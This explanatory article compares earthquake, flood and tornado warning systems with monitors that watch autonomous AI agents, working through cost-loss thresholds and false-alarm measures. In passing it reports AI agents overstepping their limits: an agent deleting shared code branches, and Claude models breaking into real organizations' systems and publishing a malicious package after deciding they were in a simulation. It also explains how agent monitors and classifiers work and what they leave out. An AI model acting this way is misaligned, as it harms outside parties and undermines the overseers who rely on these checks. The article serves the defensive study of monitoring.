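# Trading warning time against false alarms when monitoring autonomous AI agents

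## What warning systems and AI agent monitors do

An early warning system combines instruments, decision rules and messages so that an authority can warn people of a harm before it reaches them. Seismologists, tsunami centers and flood forecasters have run such systems for decades. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Companies that deploy agents have begun to build similar warning systems for them, called monitors. A monitor is a program or another AI model that scores the agent's steps for signs of harm and can raise an alert.

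Warning systems and AI agent monitors both gather evidence as a harmful process unfolds, so an early alert rests on less evidence than a late one. A seismic network that alerts on the first few seconds of data will sometimes alert for an earthquake that stays small. A monitor that stops any agent searching a folder of passwords will sometimes stop one with a good reason to look there. Waiting improves the evidence, but the shaking may arrive, or the agent may delete a database, before the alert goes out.

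### Onset, alert and harm

Onset is the moment the harmful process begins, such as when a fault starts to slip or an agent takes its first unauthorized step. The detection delay is the time from onset to the alert. The lead time is the time from the alert to the harm, such as strong shaking reaching a building or a command wiping a company's records. Press reports of "up to a minute of warning" for earthquakes refer to lead time.

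Lead time overstates what anyone can use. The message has to travel, somebody has to react to it, and the protective action takes time of its own. Subtracting all of that gives the quantity that matters:

**usable warning = time of harm − time of alert − time needed to respond**

The US Geological Survey (USGS), the federal agency behind earthquake early warning on the American West Coast, describes how the seismologist David Wald applied this subtraction in a reconstruction of the 1994 Northridge earthquake in California (USGS, 2020). He counted the time a network needs to issue an alert, 2 seconds to deliver it, and 5 seconds for people to react. After these delays, only the most lightly shaken areas would have had any warning.

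Suppose strong shaking reaches a town 15 seconds after the fault starts to slip, and the network needs 6 seconds to issue its alert. The lead time is 9 seconds. Delivering the alert and reacting to it take 7 of those, leaving 2, perhaps enough to step away from a window. According to USGS, a Bay Area commuter train needs about 10 seconds to slow from 70 to 40 miles per hour, so even a correct alert delivered instantly would come about a second too late for a train in this town to slow that much. Seismologists use the term "blind zone" for the area that strong shaking reaches before any alert can.

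Lead time is the time from onset to harm minus the detection delay, so usable warning can also be written as the time from onset to harm minus both the detection delay and the response time. In an earthquake, physics fixes the time from onset to harm, so engineers can shorten only the detection delay and the response time.

Warning time for an agent is often easier to count in steps than in seconds. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of 9,429 coding-agent runs, where a run is the full sequence of steps an agent takes on one task. Each harmful run is labeled at the step where the violation begins. An alert counts as early if it comes at that step or within the next three, because a person or an automatic switch needs roughly three steps to halt an agent. AI models wrote the runs from a catalog of 127 incident patterns, so the start of a violation is probably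 easier to pinpoint than in real logs. Because the labels mark the start of the violation rather than the harm, the test measures detection delay, not lead time. An alert two steps after the violation begins still counts as early, even if the agent has already deleted a database.

### Four outcomes and two measures of false alarms

An alert can also be wrong. Every case a warning system watches ends in one of four ways: a correct alert, a false alarm, a missed event or a correct silence. The standard teaching example dates from 1884, when John Finley, a US Army sergeant, published the results of his twice-daily forecasts of whether tornadoes would form in each of 18 regions east of the Rocky Mountains. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, gives the totals:

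| | Tornado came | No tornado came | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tornado forecast** | 28 correct alerts | 72 false alarms | 100 |
| **No tornado forecast** | 23 missed events | 2,680 correct silences | 2,703 |
| **Total** | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley announced that 96.6% of the tornado forecasts were right. A critic soon replied that a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have scored 98.2%. Overall accuracy is a nearly useless measure for rare events, because correct predictions of no event make up most of the score.

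Finley's 72 false alarms produce very different error rates depending on the denominator. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that trigger an alert, here 72 out of 2,752, or 2.6%. The false alarm ratio is the share of alerts that are false, here 72 out of 100, or 72%. This second rate is the one a farmer who took shelter at every warning would have noticed.

The two measures are closer when the event is common. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a World Meteorological Organization group, gives the example of a made-up year with 105 days of rain. The forecaster wrongly predicts rain 38 times, which is 15% of the dry days and 32% of the rain forecasts. The second percentage is about twice the first, whereas the two differ by a factor of almost thirty for Finley's tornado forecasts.

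The names are easy to confuse, since meteorologists often call the false positive rate the "false alarm rate". *CORRIGENDUM* (2009), published in *Weather and Forecasting* with the subtitle "False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?", corrects an earlier paper by the same researchers that had laid out the table of outcomes the wrong way round.

Agent monitors show the same gap. The best all-round monitor that Felicia and colleagues tested was a small OpenAI model instructed to judge each step. It caught 95.4% of harmful runs and flagged 5.6% of clean ones. If 8.1% of runs are harmful, as in their full test set of 7,935 runs, about 40% of its alerts would be false, and that share grows as harmful runs become rarer. The 5.6% comes from only 108 clean runs, six of which the monitor flagged.

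Correct silences are also hard to count because they have no natural unit. A seismic network that rightly issued no warnings yesterday was correct once, counting by day, or 86,400 times, counting by second. Counting shorter intervals lowers the false positive rate without improving the warnings. The false alarm ratio leaves out correct silences, so it is easier for a warning service to publish and for the public to check. The tolerable ratio depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a missed event.

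### How fast the clocks run

Earthquake warning systems give people seconds of notice. The stations nearest the source detect the fast but weaker P-waves, software estimates how strong the slower S-waves will be, and an alert goes out by radio or cable, which carries it faster than either wave travels. In the magnitude 9.0 earthquake off Japan in 2011, residents of the east coast had up to 15 seconds of warning. Tokyo, which is farther away, could have had as much as a minute if the system had not had technical problems, according to USGS.

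Tsunami warning systems operate on a timescale of minutes to hours. Seismic networks provide the first evidence, then deep-ocean buoys and tide gauges measure the water. The waves can cross the open ocean at up to 500 miles per hour, according to the National Center for Disaster Preparedness' *Leveraging Next-Generation Tsunami Early Warning Systems to Save Lives*. At that speed, a wave reaches a coast 100 miles from the source in 12 minutes and one 3,000 miles away in six hours. After the magnitude 8.8 earthquake near Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula in July 2025, alerts and evacuations spread from Japan to Hawaii and the US West Coast over the following hours.

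On a large river, high water can take hours or days to move downstream, and gauges along the way track its progress. A flash flood in a steep valley may arrive less than an hour after the rain.

Agents have no standard timescale. A single command can do its damage in under a second, while a whole run may last for hours. But an operator can pause an agent by holding each action until a monitor has approved or blocked it, whereas nobody can pause an earthquake while the data come in.

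### Where a monitor sits in an agent's run

A run is a loop that starts when the user sets a task. The model writes some reasoning and issues a tool call, such as a command to execute or a web page to fetch. Software carries out the call and returns the output, and the model decides what to do next. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of the monitor that the AI company built for its coding agent, describes a typical mishap. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning side copies of a code project. The agent listed the branches on a shared server, wrote a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Listing the branches was harmless, so the onset was the delete command, which would have caused harm as soon as it executed.

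A monitor that checks actions before they run can still prevent that. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can read files and edit files inside the project folder without a check. Riskier actions go to a classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks each one before it runs. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, a human takes over, or the run ends if no human is present. Anthropic measured a false positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls by its staff, and a miss rate of 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be a good deal higher or lower. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that the mode had become standard for most subscribers.

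That 0.4% is measured per action and the StepShield monitor's 5.6% per run, so the two are not comparable. If errors were independent, a run with 100 such actions would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one false block.

Other monitors watch the run as it happens, without holding up every action. They can detect a pattern that no single step would reveal, but the action that triggers the alert may already have executed. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks outside organizations that test its unreleased models for hacking ability to run such a monitor over the model's thinking, actions and network activity. If the model leaves the permitted scope, the monitor should alert a human and end the exercise. For its own test environments, the company built a stricter classifier that blocks the action before it executes, ends the task and alerts a human.

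Reviewing a run after it ends provides the best evidence, because the reviewer has the whole record, but it gives no lead time for that run. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in late July 2026 and found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organizations, the earliest in April. In one incident, a model had published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The review came too late to protect those systems, but it let the company halt its other hacking tests the same day it found the first suspicious records.

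Designers also choose what a monitor may read. The candidates are the agent's actions, the outputs its tools return and the reasoning the model writes between steps. The auto mode classifier receives only the user's messages and the tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's own prose so that a persuasive excuse cannot affect the verdict, and withholds tool outputs because a hostile web page could contain planted instructions. Adding both back made the classifier worse at catching overreach. The drawback of withholding them is that if the agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, the classifier's input does not show whether the agent found the job number in a search or made it up.

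An alert may only write a line in a log, or it may pause the run, send the record to a human reviewer or shut the agent down. A false alarm that adds a log entry does almost no harm, and in auto mode a false block usually means one retry, but a mistaken shutdown can throw away hours of work. The same score from the same monitor might therefore justify a log entry but not a shutdown.

### Forecasting harm and detecting it

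USGS's *What is the difference between earthquake early warning, earthquake forecasts, earthquake probabilities* uses "early warning" only for notifications sent after an earthquake has started, so the term refers to fast detection. A forecast gives the chance of an event within a time window, and seismologists mostly make forecasts for aftershocks. A prediction would have to specify the date and time, place and magnitude, which nobody can do. Finley's tornado warnings were forecasts, since no tornado existed when he issued them. Flood services both forecast floods from expected rain and detect them with upstream gauges.

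Most agent monitors detect harmful actions rather than predict them. A check that blocks an action before it runs is also better understood as detection, with zero delay, because its evidence is the harmful step itself, fully written out and waiting to execute. Earthquakes have no comparable stage at which the whole event can be seen before it happens.

Forecasting would mean flagging a run before the agent has proposed anything unauthorized, and it is hard to score. Felicia and colleagues count a flag before onset as a false alarm and give it no credit for timing. Their results show why, though the rule seems harsh on a monitor that picked up real signs of trouble. A detector built from 847 text patterns fired an average of five steps before onset in the harmful runs it flagged, but it also flagged 78% of the clean runs, so its early flags don't show that it could foresee harm.

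Advance signs are most likely to appear in the model's written reasoning. Anthropic reports that in the package incident, the model noted early in the run that publishing the package would be a real-world attack if this were the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. A monitor with access to that reasoning would have had some warning before the upload. But a model in a harmless test might well write the same thing, and Anthropic does not report how many did, so the false alarm ratio for such an alert is unknown.

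## When an uncertain warning is worth acting on

Protective action means giving something up, whether or not the harm was coming. A council that salts its roads pays for the salt on nights when no ice forms, and an operator who stops an agent loses the work in progress even if the agent was behaving properly. For about a century, meteorologists have used a simple model of this choice with three quantities: C, the cost of the protective action; L, the loss that the action would prevent; and p, the probability of harm.

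### The cost-loss rule

Someone who acts pays C for certain. Someone who does nothing loses L with probability p and otherwise loses nothing, which comes to pL on average. Acting is cheaper in the long run when C is less than pL, so the rule is:

**act when p > C/L**

The fraction C/L is the cost-loss ratio. Suppose stopping an agent wastes $100 of work (C), and the deletion it may be about to carry out would cost $10,000 (L). The ratio is 0.01, so the operator should stop the agent whenever the chance of that deletion is above 1%. At exactly 1%, 99 out of 100 stops would be unnecessary, but the operator would still break even, because the 100 stops cost $10,000 and the one prevented deletion saves $10,000.

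*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) assigns costs to Aesop's fable. Responding to a shout costs the villagers $60, because six of them each lose an hour's work at $10. A wolf that kills three sheep at $200 each costs them $600. The ratio is 0.1, so the boy should shout whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10%. Up to 90% of his shouts could then be false alarms, though the share would be lower if he was sometimes surer than 10%.

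The Swedish meteorologist Anders Ångström wrote about the value of weather warnings in these terms in 1922. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) credits Allan Murphy of Oregon State University with the methods for measuring what probability forecasts are worth to decision-makers. David Richardson later applied the model to ECMWF's own forecasts, starting with *Skill and relative economic value of the ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System* (1998). Forecasters still use it. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), which forecasts extreme rain up to six hours ahead, measures the value of its forecasts by the same rule.

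Real cost-loss ratios tend to be low. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* collects published estimates of 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra fuel on aircraft and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. All of these users should act on some warnings that are probably wrong.

Choosing the wrong threshold can make a good forecast worthless. In *Obtaining economic value from the EPS*, Richardson measured the value of six-day temperature forecasts for Europe on a scale where 0 is the better of always acting and never acting, and 100% is a perfect forecast. A user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.1 got 40% of the possible value by acting whenever the forecast probability reached 10%, but got none by waiting for a probability above 50%.

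The rule needs two adjustments to apply to agents. First, L covers only the loss that acting would still prevent. If an agent has already leaked half of a customer database, stopping it can save only the other half. Second, a correct stop may cost less than a mistaken one, since nobody wanted the work a harmful run was doing. Richardson's general version of the model allows for this. If a correct stop costs nothing and a mistaken one costs C, the threshold becomes C/(L + C). This lowers the threshold only from 1% to 0.99% in the $100 and $10,000 example, but from 100% to 50% when a mistaken stop costs as much as the harm.

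### A perfect earthquake system that still errs

Low thresholds matter even more when the size of the harm is hard to predict. Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019), in *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, imagined a warning system far better than any real one. It receives an earthquake's final size and location the moment the fault begins to slip, and it computes the median shaking for every site without error. Its only uncertainty is how far the actual shaking at a site will differ from that median.

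Observed earthquake shaking has a standard deviation of about a factor of two around the predicted median. If the predicted median for a site is 20% of the acceleration of gravity (20%g), which is very strong shaking, the site will get between 10%g and 40%g about two-thirds of the time.

Minson and colleagues simulated 10 million earthquakes spread at random across California and drew the actual shaking for each from this distribution. They then considered a user who suffers damage when shaking exceeds 20%g. The obvious policy is to alert that user when the predicted median reaches 20%g, which is when the probability of damage reaches 0.5. Under that policy, the perfect system missed 72% of damaging earthquakes, and 31% of its alerts were false. The researchers found similar proportions when they tested four Californian cities using a simulated catalog of 480,000 years of earthquakes.

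The misses come from the number of small earthquakes. An earthquake one magnitude unit smaller shakes a given site about half as hard, but such earthquakes are ten times as common. Only 0.051% of the simulated earthquakes had a predicted median above 20%g. Far more had a median somewhat below that. Few of those shook much harder than predicted, but the ones that did outnumbered the damaging earthquakes that the system had predicted.

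Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but makes the system miss more damaging earthquakes. If the user waits for a probability of 0.9, which requires a predicted median of 48.6%g, only 6% of alerts are false, but the system misses 98% of damaging earthquakes. If the user acts at a probability of 0.1, or a predicted median of 8.2%g, the system misses 27% of damaging earthquakes, and 70% of alerts are false.

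The same thing can happen to an agent monitor whose probabilities are exactly right. Suppose it gives 1,000 runs a 10% chance of being harmful and 50 runs an 80% chance. On average, 100 of the first group and 40 of the second will be harmful. An operator who investigates only runs above 50% will miss an average of 100 of the 140 harmful runs, or 71%, because mildly suspicious runs are so much more common.

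### How much money the alerts save

To decide between thresholds, Minson and colleagues calculated what share of earthquake losses an alert system would save. Without alerts, a user pays for the damage in every damaging earthquake. With alerts, the user pays for damage only in the missed ones, but also pays for protective action after every alert, true or false. The saving, as a share of the original losses, is:

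**cost reduction = (1 − (1 + f)/r) / (1 + m)**

Here r is the preventable damage divided by the cost of action, the inverse of the cost-loss ratio. For each correct alert, f is the number of false alerts and m is the number of missed events, so both differ from the percentages above. When 70% of alerts are false, f is 70/30, or about 2.3. When the system misses 27% of damaging earthquakes, m is 27/73, or about 0.37.

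For a user with r = 100, damage costs a hundred times as much as protection. At a threshold of 0.5, f is 0.45 and m is 2.57, and the formula gives a saving of 28%. At a threshold of 0.05, or a predicted median of 6.4%g, the saving rises to 80%, although 79% of the alerts are false. Each correct alert comes with nearly four false ones, but acting on all five costs less than 5% of the damage that the correct alert prevents.

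Minson and colleagues report those two savings. The other figures in this table come from putting their error rates into the formula. A negative number means the user would be better off without alerts.

| Damage ÷ cost of action | Act at 0.9 | Act at 0.5 | Act at 0.1 | Act at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **r = 100** | 2% | 28% | 71% | 80% |
| **r = 5** | 2% | 20% | 24% | about 4% |
| **r = 2** | 1% | 8% | −49% | about −115% |

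The r = 5 row describes Minson and colleagues' hypothetical printer, whose presses jam in strong shaking and cost $1,000 to repair. An orderly shutdown costs $200 in lost work, so even perfect alerts could cut the printer's earthquake losses by at most 80%. With realistic shaking, the printer does best near the cost-loss threshold of 0.2. At a threshold of 0.05, false alerts cancel almost all of the benefit.

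Ducking under a desk takes a few seconds and has almost no downside, so r is very large and people should do it even when damaging shaking is unlikely. For r = 100, the cost-loss rule would put the threshold at 0.01, which is lower than any in the table and corresponds to a predicted median of about 4%g. At the other extreme, an emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor costs more than $250 million, not counting the wear that shortens the reactor's life, and Minson and colleagues doubt that early warning is a good tool for that decision.

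Agent operators need a separate threshold for each action they might take in response to a warning, because a false alarm is more disruptive if it shuts down every agent in a company than if it holds one command for a second opinion.

These savings are upper limits for alerts of this kind, because real systems also make mistakes about the earthquake itself. *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes* replayed the February 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye through the warning software EPIC. The software at first mislocated one of the earthquakes, and an analysis that assumes perfect knowledge of the source leaves out such errors. Minson and colleagues also did not consider whether each alert would arrive in time to be useful.

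### Acting now or waiting

The cost-loss rule assumes the decision is made once, but a monitor can usually wait for the agent's next step and learn more before deciding. Waiting avoids some unnecessary stops but gives a harmful run more time to do damage.

*A now* is the loss that acting now would avoid, and *A later* is the smaller loss that acting later would still avoid. For simplicity, we assume that after waiting, the operator would know for certain whether the run was harmful.

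An operator who acts now pays C and avoids a loss of *A now* with probability p, for an average gain of p × *A now* − C. An operator who waits pays C only if the run turns out to be harmful, for an average gain of p × (*A later* − C). Waiting has the larger gain only if:

**(1 − p) × C > p × (A now − A later)**

The left side is the average loss from an unnecessary stop, which waiting would avoid. The right side is the average extra harm that the delay would allow.

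Suppose a monitor gives a 5% chance that an agent is about to start deleting customer records. Stopping the agent costs $100. Stopping it now would avoid a loss of $10,000, but by the time the evidence is conclusive, only $1,000 of that will be avoidable. Waiting saves an average of 0.95 × $100 = $95 by avoiding needless stops, but loses an average of 0.05 × $9,000 = $450 through damage that an earlier stop would have prevented. The operator should stop the agent now, even though the stop will be a mistake 19 times out of 20. After subtracting the cost of stopping, acting now is worth $400 on average, and waiting is worth $45.

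That result depends mostly on how fast the avoidable loss falls. Solving the inequality for p shows that the operator should wait only if p is below about 1.1%. If the avoidable loss fell only from $10,000 to $9,900 before the next check, the operator should wait at any probability below 50%. If delay did no harm, waiting would always be better. The calculation assumes that *A later* is still larger than C. Otherwise, a late stop would not be worth making, and the simple rule would apply again.

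In practice, the next check will rarely show for certain whether a run is harmful, so waiting is worth less. The best all-round monitor in the StepShield tests caught 95.4% of harmful runs and flagged 5.6% of clean ones. If the next check were equally accurate, even on runs that had already raised suspicion, the value of waiting would drop from $45 to about $38.

Pausing the agent can make waiting much more attractive. If a pause costs $5 and keeps the avoidable loss at $10,000 while a reviewer determines for certain whether the warning is correct, the average gain is $490, compared with $400 for stopping the run outright. This works only if the pause prevents further harm, which it would not do if the agent had already published a malicious package.

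Weather forecasters face a version of the problem in which delay makes protection more expensive. Jewson, Scher and Messori (2020), in *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?*, give the example of an outdoor event planned for Saturday. Canceling on Friday costs more than canceling on Thursday, but Friday's forecast will probably be better. They found that the organizer needs to know Thursday's probability of bad weather and also how likely the forecast is to change by Friday, and by how much.

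*Decide now or wait for the next forecast?* (Messori, Jewson and Scher, 2021) reports that its method led to better decisions than three simpler ones in most settings when applied to real temperature forecasts. In the 2020 paper, the best of the simpler methods beat it in some settings.

An agent operator would need similar records, showing both how often runs with a certain score turn out to be harmful and what usually happens to that score over the next few steps. If 5% of runs with that score are harmful, and the score barely changes until the harmful command appears, waiting will delay the response without providing better evidence.

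### How warning time changes what people can save

Researchers have estimated how avoidable loss depends on warning time for floods. Verkade and Werner (2011), in *Estimating the benefits of single value and probability forecasting for flood warning*, studied the White Cart Water, a small, fast-rising river that floods homes in southern Glasgow. They estimated average damage without warnings at £394,695 a year. They worked out which household goods people could move in a given number of hours, and assumed that a warning would achieve half of the possible saving because some residents would not hear it or act on it effectively.

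| Warning time, with perfect forecasts | Average damage avoided per year | Share of total damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | £7,824 | 2% |
| 2 hours | £10,055 | 3% |
| 3 hours | £10,566 | 3% |
| 4 hours | £35,221 | 9% |
| 5 or 6 hours | £44,782 | 11% |

These amounts exclude the cost of responding. The shares are small partly because Verkade and Werner assumed there was too little time to protect the buildings themselves.

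The benefit of a flood warning rises in jumps as warning time increases, because at certain points residents gain enough time to save another category of belongings. Delaying the warning from four hours before the flood to three adds about £24,700 a year in avoidable damage, while delaying it from three hours to two adds only about £500. Whether a forecaster should wait another hour for more data therefore depends heavily on how much warning time is left.

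The loss that can be prevented by stopping an agent can also drop suddenly. An agent that has read a password may carry it through twenty harmless steps, and stopping it at any of them would keep the password from leaking. Once it sends the password to an outside server, most of the chance to prevent harm is gone. Waiting for more evidence does little harm during the earlier steps, but waiting until after an irreversible action does a lot, so it makes sense to require less evidence for an alert just before such an action.

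Forecasts for the White Cart also became less accurate the further ahead they were made. Verkade and Werner tested almost eleven years of reconstructed forecasts, each giving a single predicted water level. One hour ahead, there were 10 correct warnings, 2 missed floods and no false alarms. Six hours ahead, there were 6 correct warnings, 9 missed floods and 3 false alarms. A five-hour warning gave the lowest total cost for users with cost-loss ratios up to about 0.8, and a one-hour warning was best above that. A six-hour warning was worse than a five-hour one because it added errors but no further savings.

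The forecasters could also choose a probability threshold. Three hours ahead, a threshold of 0.1 caught all 15 floods with 17 false alarms, while a threshold of 0.5 caught 11 with 5 false alarms. The lower threshold is clearly better for a user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.1. Responding to its 32 alarms costs as much as the avoidable damage from 3.2 floods. The higher threshold costs as much as 5.6 floods, with 1.6 for responding to its 16 alarms and 4 for the floods it missed.

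With so few floods, one or two events could change the ranking of nearby thresholds or warning times. The tests also used the rain that actually fell, but a real forecaster would have to predict some of it, so real forecasts would be less accurate. Still, the tests show that the longest available warning isn't necessarily the best.

### What the rule takes for granted

This arithmetic is reliable only if the probability used in it is accurate. A monitor's score of 0.05 is a 5% probability only if about 5% of the runs with that score turn out to be harmful. Richardson notes that forecasters can usually correct a biased score by replacing it with how often the event followed that score in the past. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) checks weather forecasts more directly by comparing the cost each forecast leads a user to expect with the cost the user then bears. It checks each forecast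 separately because an average can hide poor individual results.

Low thresholds are harder to apply because they require telling small probabilities apart. Weather centers often estimate a probability by running many slightly different forecasts and counting how many contain the event. Ten forecasts cannot distinguish a 1% chance from a 5% chance. In an idealized study that Richardson describes, going from 10 forecasts to 50 helped users generally, but for a rare event, adding more than 50 mainly helped users with low cost-loss ratios. An operator who wants to stop agents at a 1% chance of harm has a similar problem. Out of 300 past runs with the same score, about three would be harmful if the true rate were 1% and about one if it were 0.3%, a difference that chance alone could easily produce.

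The loss may be even less certain than the probability. Verkade and Werner point out that users may not know their cost-loss ratio, and that it can change with the height of the flood and the length of the warning. For agents, the loss could vary enormously. Suppose one kind of leak costs $1,000 nine times out of ten and $1 million otherwise. The average loss is $100,900, so with a stopping cost of $100 the threshold should be about 0.1%. An operator who used the typical loss of $1,000 would set it at 10%, a hundred times too high.

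Using the average also assumes that the operator cares only about long-run expense. A small company that could not survive a $10,000 loss might pay $100 to remove a 0.5% chance of it, although the expected loss is only $50. Richardson shows that this risk aversion lowers the threshold for acting below C/L, and suggests that most users are probably risk-averse. Users have to say which gambles they would accept, but they don't have to put every outcome in dollars.

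The basic model also assumes that one person knows the probability, bears the burden of the action and suffers the loss. With agents, these may be three different parties. A monitor's developer sets the threshold, a customer loses work when the monitor stops a run by mistake, and a stranger may own the server that the agent damages. When the Claude model's malicious package ran on outside systems, part of the loss fell on outsiders who had no say in the threshold. An operator who counts only its own losses will set the threshold too high for those outsiders.

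Even when the same person bears the cost and the loss, someone else usually supplies the warning. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, had 240 students play 100 rounds of a cost-loss game for money. In each round they could pay 25 or 75 tokens, depending on their group, to avoid the risk of losing 100. Some students saw only the probability of loss, others saw only a recommendation, and the rest saw both or neither.

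Recommendations worked better than probabilities for students when the best choice was the one that made sense without a forecast, but probabilities worked better when the forecast called for a different choice, as an alert normally does. Giving students both captured most of the benefit of each. This favors alerts that tell the person reviewing an agent the estimated chance of harm as well as advising them to stop the run.

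Finally, the rule assumes that false alarms don't affect how people respond to later warnings. Roulston and Smith instead let compliance fall as the warning threshold fell. In one case with a cost-loss ratio of 0.01, raising the threshold to about 0.30 was best for users who were moderately intolerant of false alarms, and it cut their expected costs by more than half. In other cases, where confident forecasts were rare and users ignored almost anything less than certain, raising the threshold saved less than 5%. Roulston and Smith chose these compliance curves for illustration, so the size of the correction depends on how people actually react to false alarms. An automatic block needs no such correction unless its mistakes lead someone to switch it off.

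## Why earlier earthquake warnings are less certain

The cost-loss rule requires a probability. For an earthquake, that probability changes from second to second, partly because a large earthquake looks like a small one at first.

### From the first waves to a phone alert

P-waves travel at about 7 kilometers per second and the stronger S-waves at about 4. Suppose an earthquake starts 14 kilometers from the nearest seismometer and 80 kilometers from a town. The P-waves reach the seismometer after 2 seconds, and the S-waves reach the town after 20. That leaves 18 seconds to analyze the data, send the alert and react.

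*What Is an Earthquake Early Warning?*, part of a Japanese guidebook, describes how the Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA) predicts shaking. Software estimates the earthquake's location and magnitude from the first P-waves, then predicts when the S-waves will reach each area and how strongly they will shake it. As more instruments detect the waves, the prediction improves, but less time remains before the shaking starts. ShakeAlert, the USGS system for the American West Coast, works in much the same way.

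Magnitude measures the size of the whole earthquake, while intensity measures the shaking at one place. JMA's intensity scale runs from 0 to 7 but has ten levels, because 5 and 6 are each split into lower and upper. The agency issues a public warning when it predicts shaking of at least 5-lower somewhere, a level at which many people want to hold on to something. Since 2023 it has also warned of the slow swaying that affects tall buildings.

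In 2018 JMA added a second method, called PLUM, that predicts shaking without estimating the earthquake's magnitude. It assumes that places near an instrument will soon shake about as hard as the instrument has already measured. This evidence is more reliable than an estimate from P-waves, but it is available only after strong shaking has reached an instrument.

JMA used both methods when a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck Kumamoto, in southern Japan, on July 28, 2026. According to its *Earthquake Early Warnings Issued* for July 2026, the first public warning came 3.8 seconds after detection. It relied on measured shaking and covered only two areas. Less than two seconds later, the software had estimated a magnitude of 6.3, and JMA extended the warning to much of the island of Kyushu. Shaking in Kumamoto reached 7, the top of the scale.

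### Why a large earthquake starts out looking small

A rupture begins at one point and spreads along the fault at roughly 3 kilometers per second, so breaking 200 kilometers of fault takes over a minute. After the first second, an earthquake that will reach magnitude 8 and one that is about to stop at magnitude 5 have both broken only a small patch of rock.

Seismologists have disagreed about whether the first few seconds of an earthquake help predict its final size. Some researchers assumed that they do when estimating warning times. If that were right, a warning system could identify a great earthquake almost at once, and waiting for more data would add little.

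Minson, Meier and colleagues (2018) took the opposite view in *The limits of earthquake early warning*. They cited recordings of shallow earthquakes between magnitudes 4 and 8, in which the beginnings of small and large ruptures were indistinguishable. They also compared JMA's live magnitude estimates for three large Japanese earthquakes with later reconstructions of the ruptures. The live estimates rose slightly behind the growing ruptures and did not jump ahead to the final magnitude.

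A more recent earthquake shows the same climb. On April 20, 2026, a magnitude 7.7 earthquake struck off the Sanriku coast of northeastern Japan. JMA's *Earthquake Early Warnings Issued* for April 2026 gives 40 successive estimates, including these:

| Seconds after detection | Estimated magnitude | Highest predicted intensity |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | 4.7 | 2 or more |
| 9.0 | 6.0 | 3 or more |
| 11.0 | 6.2 | 4 |
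| 16.9 | 6.9 | 4 |
| **19.8 (public warning)** | **7.1** | **4 to 5-lower** |
| 25.8 | 6.7 | 4 |
| 39.0 | 7.5 | 5-lower to 5-upper |

The first estimate was three magnitude units too low, equivalent to about one thirty-thousandth of the earthquake's actual energy. Some of the later rise in the estimates probably came from more stations reporting rather than from the rupture growing. Six seconds after the public warning, the predicted shaking had fallen back below the level that justifies a warning, before rising again. Instruments recorded shaking as strong as 5-upper, so the warning was correct.

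### How long an alert has to wait

If nobody can predict an earthquake's final size, the earliest possible alert depends on how quickly the rupture grows. Minson and colleagues calculated that limit for an imaginary system that always has the earthquake's correct location and current size and issues alerts without delay. They considered shaking from 2% of gravity (2%g), which is light, to 20%g.

The calculation assumes a user who wants an alert whenever shaking will exceed some threshold. A standard equation relating magnitude, distance and shaking gives the smallest earthquake that would typically produce that much shaking at the user's location. For a threshold of 2%g at 100 kilometers, that is about magnitude 6.7. The system can't send the alert until it is clear that the earthquake will reach that magnitude.

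The next step is to work out how long an earthquake of that size lasts. For a rupture that spreads outward in a circle, the formula is:

**duration = (8.47 × M₀ ÷ (Δσ × β³))^(1/3)**

Here M₀ is the seismic moment, a measure of an earthquake's size based on how much of the fault slips and how far. Δσ is the stress that the slip releases, and β is the speed of S-waves. The researchers set these at 5 megapascals and 3.5 kilometers per second. Each extra unit of magnitude multiplies the moment by about 32. Since duration grows with the cube root of moment, the earthquake lasts about 3.2 times as long. An earthquake of magnitude 5 lasts around 1 second, one of magnitude 6.7 about 8 seconds, and one of magnitude 8 about 37 seconds.

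The system can send an alert before the rupture ends. Earthquakes tend to speed up and slow down fairly symmetrically, so one that is still speeding up after 3 seconds will probably last at least 6 seconds, which would make it at least about magnitude 6.5. Minson and colleagues therefore set the earliest alert at half the duration of the smallest earthquake large enough to warrant an alert.

Two of their cases show how much the threshold matters. The arrival times follow from dividing the distance by 3.5 kilometers per second:

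| | 2%g at 100 km | 10%g at 65 km |
|---|---|---|
| **Magnitude needed** | about 6.7 | about 8 |
| **Earliest alert** | about 4 s | about 18 s |
| **S-waves arrive** | 28.6 s | 18.6 s |
| **Warning time** | about 25 s | about 0.6 s |

In an example from Minson and colleagues, processing, delivery and response take a total of 5 seconds. The first user would still have about 20 seconds, but the second would receive the alert after the strong shaking had begun.

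Being farther from an earthquake does not reliably give people more warning. The waves take longer to arrive, but the earthquake also has to be larger to produce the same shaking, and the system takes longer to identify a larger earthquake. Producing shaking of 10% of gravitational acceleration (10%g) takes a magnitude 5 earthquake at a distance of 7 kilometers, but a magnitude 8 earthquake at 65 kilometers.

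### Low thresholds buy time

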